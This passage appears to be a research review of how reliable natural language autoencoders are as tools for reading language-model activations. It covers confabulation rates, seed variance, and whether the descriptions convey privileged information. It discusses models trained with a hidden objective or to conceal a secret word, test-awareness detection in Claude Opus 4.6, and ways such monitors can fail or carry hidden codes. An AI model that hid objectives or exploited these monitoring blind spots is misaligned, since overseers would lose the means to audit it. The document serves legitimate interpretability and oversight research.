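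Lek and colleagues also retrained NLAs for three models and found that an index of confabulation rose as reconstruction improved (correlations of 0.78 to 0.96). The index averages the share of unsupported claims and the number of writing defects, each relative to its starting value. Judging by their other figures, the share of unsupported claims rose by less than a fifth, while writing defects roughly doubled. The index therefore rose mostly because the writing got worse, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also observed, so the result conflicts less with Anthropic's flat rate than it seems to.

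### Flow-NLA and training against false claims

The standard reward gives no credit for some kinds of true information. Lek and colleagues illustrate this with a vector that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions. But left and right cancel out, so the reconstructor's best guess is no closer on average than without the description, and the verbalizer gets no extra reward.

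The alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor both the description and a noisy copy of the vector, from which it has to remove the noise. Suppose the noisy copy lies halfway between right and up. The reconstructor can now infer from the word "horizontal" that the original vector points right, and the verbalizer gets credit for the word. In the table, "retrained" means trained with the standard reward.

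| | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Share of text in such claims | Writing defects per description | Correct classifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, released by Anthropic | 92.6% | 74.8% | 2.45 | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained | 83.7% | 68.3% | 1.63 | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 54.7% | 0.99 | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B, released by Anthropic | 83.1% | 67.5% | 1.78 | 84.7% |
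| Gemma-3-12B, retrained | 77.8% | 44.2% | 1.38 | 84.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 33.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, retrained | 81.3% | 41.5% | 1.50 | 77.5% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 38.9% | 0.75 | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions are better supported and better written for all three models, with little loss of usefulness. Most of their claims are still unsupported, though, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward can still favour unsupported wording. The table also gives a rough idea of how much training runs can differ. The released and retrained NLAs for Qwen use the same basic method with different training data, and their rates of unsupported claims differ by 9 points. Flow-NLA improves on the retrained version by 12 points. Training each method several times would show how much of that improvement is due to chance.

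Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding true claims directly. A language model compared each description with the text and with sampled continuations, and they added its rating to the reward for the last 50 of 550 training steps. This made claims about the text noticeably more accurate. When they had applied a similar reward throughout training, false claims also became rarer, but apparently because the descriptions became vaguer. For a text about a Korean language programme, one such description began by mentioning an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation". Vague claims like this are easy to repeat and hard to contradict, so a reliability study of verbalizers also has to measure how informative the descriptions are.

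### Themes and repeated claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that a given claim is true. They ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the claims it made. Broad claims were more reliable than specific ones. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA was right about the general subject but named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Most of the false claims were still related to the text.

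Claims in the description of a text's final token were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of the nine tokens before it. The reconstructor was a weaker guide to whether a claim was true. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims.

Checking for repetition is a kind of reliability test, with token position as the facet. But neighbouring positions are far from independent. In models of this kind, the vector at each position depends on that token and all the tokens before it (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*). The vector for "again" therefore depends on the same text as the vector for "delayed", plus one more word. The same verbalizer also describes both vectors, so if it tends to add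 Waterloo to its descriptions of any text about late trains, it could do so both times.

Whether positions are independent can make a large difference to how much a claim's recurrence raises the probability that it is true. Suppose a quarter of specific claims are true, and that a true claim has a 60% chance of reappearing at another position, compared with 20% for a false one. One recurrence triples the odds that the claim is true, raising its probability from 25% to 50%. Three recurrences would raise it to 90% if the positions were independent, but it would stay at 50% if the other two positions duplicated the first.

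Repeated claims may be true more often partly because they tend to be broad. The theme of a passage lasts for many tokens, so broad claims will recur more often than specific ones, and they are also more often true. To test whether repetition is itself evidence that a claim is true, researchers would have to compare repeated and isolated claims that are equally specific.

A claim that appears only once may still be correct, because some information is present only at particular tokens. Blasi Núñez and colleagues combined the vectors of three words, as in "king − man + woman", and checked how often the description contained the expected fourth word ("queen"). With vectors taken at the words themselves, the descriptions contained the expected word 80% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. With vectors taken at the marker that opens the model's reply, the figure for Qwen was 54%. At the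 next token, no model's descriptions contained any of the expected words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 gave an answer that contradicted a tool's output. The descriptions referred to deception at the token where the model stated the answer, but not at the tokens before it.

### Repeated generations and training runs

Generating several descriptions from the same vector is a simpler check, but the result depends on how researchers combine them. Blasi Núñez and colleagues generate four per vector and report both the share of descriptions that contain the target word and the share of vectors with at least one such description. If each description has an independent 30% chance of containing the word, the first share is 30% and the second is 76%. With ten descriptions per vector, the second would be 97%.

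The same issue affects Anthropic's best-known NLA result, that Claude Opus 4.6 seems to recognise tests more often than its output shows. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions indicated awareness of being evaluated. Anthropic reports that this rule flagged 26% of problems on a coding benchmark and under 1% of ordinary Claude.ai conversations. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per token, the rule would flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake, and sampling more tokens would raise that figure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and recommend using the results only to compare conditions. They estimated the noise level at 4% from 50 coding transcripts, two of which had been flagged, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%.

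Generating more descriptions can't remove errors specific to one training run. Bazzani and Mossing trained each of their NLA designs three times with different random seeds. One test checked whether the descriptions would reveal that the language model Qwen3-8B had invented a fact during a clerical task. Results varied so much between seeds that Bazzani and Mossing did not use the test to compare designs. They had generated 48 descriptions per case, which should average out most of the randomness in wording, so the training runs must have differed considerably.

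Averaged over 12 training runs, all test scores improved during the first 100 steps, but some later fell even as reconstruction kept improving. An NLA's descriptions can also depend on the layer it is trained on. In an audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, an NLA trained just before the middle of the network produced terms related to a model's hidden objective, while NLAs trained at a later layer did not.

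### Identification without explanation

In March 2026, two months before Anthropic's paper, Sviatoslav Chalnev described a similar system on the forum LessWrong. Its descriptions matched the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports that Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation "that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good".

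Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the general argument in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the reward depends on how close the reconstructed vector is to the original, not on whether the description is true. Their example is a description with two parts. The first identifies the state by listing apologetic words that activate it, such as "sorry". The second explains what the state does by claiming that the model is preparing to break bad news gently. If the reconstructor can find the right vector from the first part alone, deleting the second does not change the score. Replacing the second part with a false explanation, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only to the extent that the new words move the reconstructed vector.

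They read Anthropic's deletion experiment in the same way. Removing false claims related to the text did more damage than removing unrelated ones, as expected if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the text. All the deleted claims were about the input, so the experiment didn't test explanations of what the model was doing.

The best evidence against this argument comes from editing descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a system prompt that rewarded even numbers and a user request for an odd one. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description at one token and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors. Adding the difference between the vectors to the model's activations made it choose odd numbers much more often, so the words about reward must correspond to something that affects behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept this but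 point out that the state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output, and that each would respond to the edit in the same way. They also note that the evidence came from the intervention, not the reconstruction score. They recommend that NLA users report identifying and explanatory claims separately, and treat the explanatory ones as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them.

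Denamganaï tested a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by giving its reconstructor two descriptions and checking which one produced a vector closer to the true activation. When the alternative described a different conversation, the right description produced the closer vector in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", the original produced the closer vector only 60.2% of the time. With 35 conversations, the 95% interval is 47% to 73%, which includes chance. The false claims increased the reconstruction error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while light rewording that left every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees.

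The 60.2% success rate may be too low, because Denamganaï assumes that the NLA's original description is true. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of claims from what appears to be the same NLA were unsupported or contradicted. If the replaced claim was already false, neither version should be preferred. If half of the comparisons were like this and the reconstructor performed at chance on them, its success rate on the rest would be about 70%, still far below its perfect accuracy at telling conversations apart.

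Identification rates like these measure reliability but not validity. A verbalizer that always wrote "ferry" for trains could score perfectly if the reconstructor had learned to map "ferry" back to trains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French did little harm to reconstruction, which is good evidence against a hidden code in the exact wording. But this test would not reveal the ferry error, because the translation would still describe a ferry. According to Denamganaï, Michael Zhang and Alex Turner came close to creating such a system. They warm-started one NLA on implausible claims, and it reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal one. A language model judged 0.7% of its claims plausible, though the figure for the normal NLA was also low, at 7.6%.

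### Privileged information

People use verbalizers hoping to learn something about a model that its input doesn't reveal. Millicent Li and colleagues questioned whether verbalizers provide such information in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, first posted in 2025. According to Denamganaï's summary of their results, the benchmarks for verbalizers could be solved from the input text alone, and verbalizers often reported facts stored in their own weights instead of those of the model they were describing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that their own tests share the first problem, since they expect a language model with the full input to score highly on them.

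Bazzani and Mossing provide a partial reply. They chose three facts that Qwen3-8B is bad at stating when it reads a text: a blog author's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. When they replaced the text with NLA descriptions of four to eight of its activations, Qwen answered more accurately for nearly all of the 32 wordings of the question. The information must have come through the activations, since the verbalizer saw nothing else. However, Qwen may only have represented clues, such as missing articles, from which the verbalizer inferred the native language. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model would not have needed the NLA for these facts.

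In Anthropic's audit of a model with a hidden objective, automated auditors with an NLA found the root cause 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. But the NLA was itself a copy of the model with the hidden objective, so its descriptions could have come from its own weights rather than the activations. Researchers could test this by giving it activations from an unmodified model and checking whether its descriptions still mention the objective.

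The secret-word experiments by Blasi Núñez and colleagues largely avoid both objections. The researchers used versions of each model trained to hide a secret word, but took the verbalizer from the original model, which had never learned the word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's on the same text and had the verbalizer describe the difference. For most of the altered models, the descriptions contained the secret word, and the most informative positions came before the user's message. Neither the text nor the verbalizer's weights could have supplied the word. This is strong evidence that verbalizers can convey privileged information, at least about something added by a short round of training. It is weaker evidence about ordinary descriptions, because subtracting the original activations removes most of what the input contributes.

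Other results suggest that ordinary descriptions mainly contain information from the input. Denamganaï cites Audrey Anurin's finding that the released NLAs act largely as summarisers, and that one model's reconstructor can use another model's descriptions with a moderate loss. Bazzani and Mossing cite Adam Karvonen and colleagues, who found that NLAs gave no improvement over the transcript alone in predicting whether changing the prompt would alter a model's behaviour.

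### A generalizability study of verbalizers

A generalizability study would cross documents with training runs, so that several independently trained verbalizers describe the same vectors. It would also sample several positions from each document and several generations from each vector, and more than one judge would score every description. Position is a facet if the claim is about the whole document, such as the writer's native language, because positions are then interchangeable and differences between them are error. If the claim is about what the model was computing at the word "delayed", the position is part of the object of measurement.

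In an invented example for claims about whole documents, the variance components are 0.04 for documents, 0.02 for positions within a document, 0.02 for training runs doing better on some documents than others, and 0.08 for differences between generations.

| Positions | Training runs | Generations per vector and run | Descriptions per document | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
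| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 48 | 48 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.69 |

Twelve descriptions spread over positions and training runs are more reliable than 48 from one vector and one verbalizer. The positions would have to be far apart, because the calculation treats them as independent. The training runs take the most compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the reward stage alone took Fraser-Taliente and colleagues a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The runs should also start from different summaries, preferably by different models, since verbalizers with the same warm start could inherit the same mistakes.

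The study would need two controls. Comparing descriptions of unrelated documents would show how much of the agreement comes from the verbalizers' stock phrases. Having a language model write the same kind of description from the text alone would show which claims can be made without the activation.
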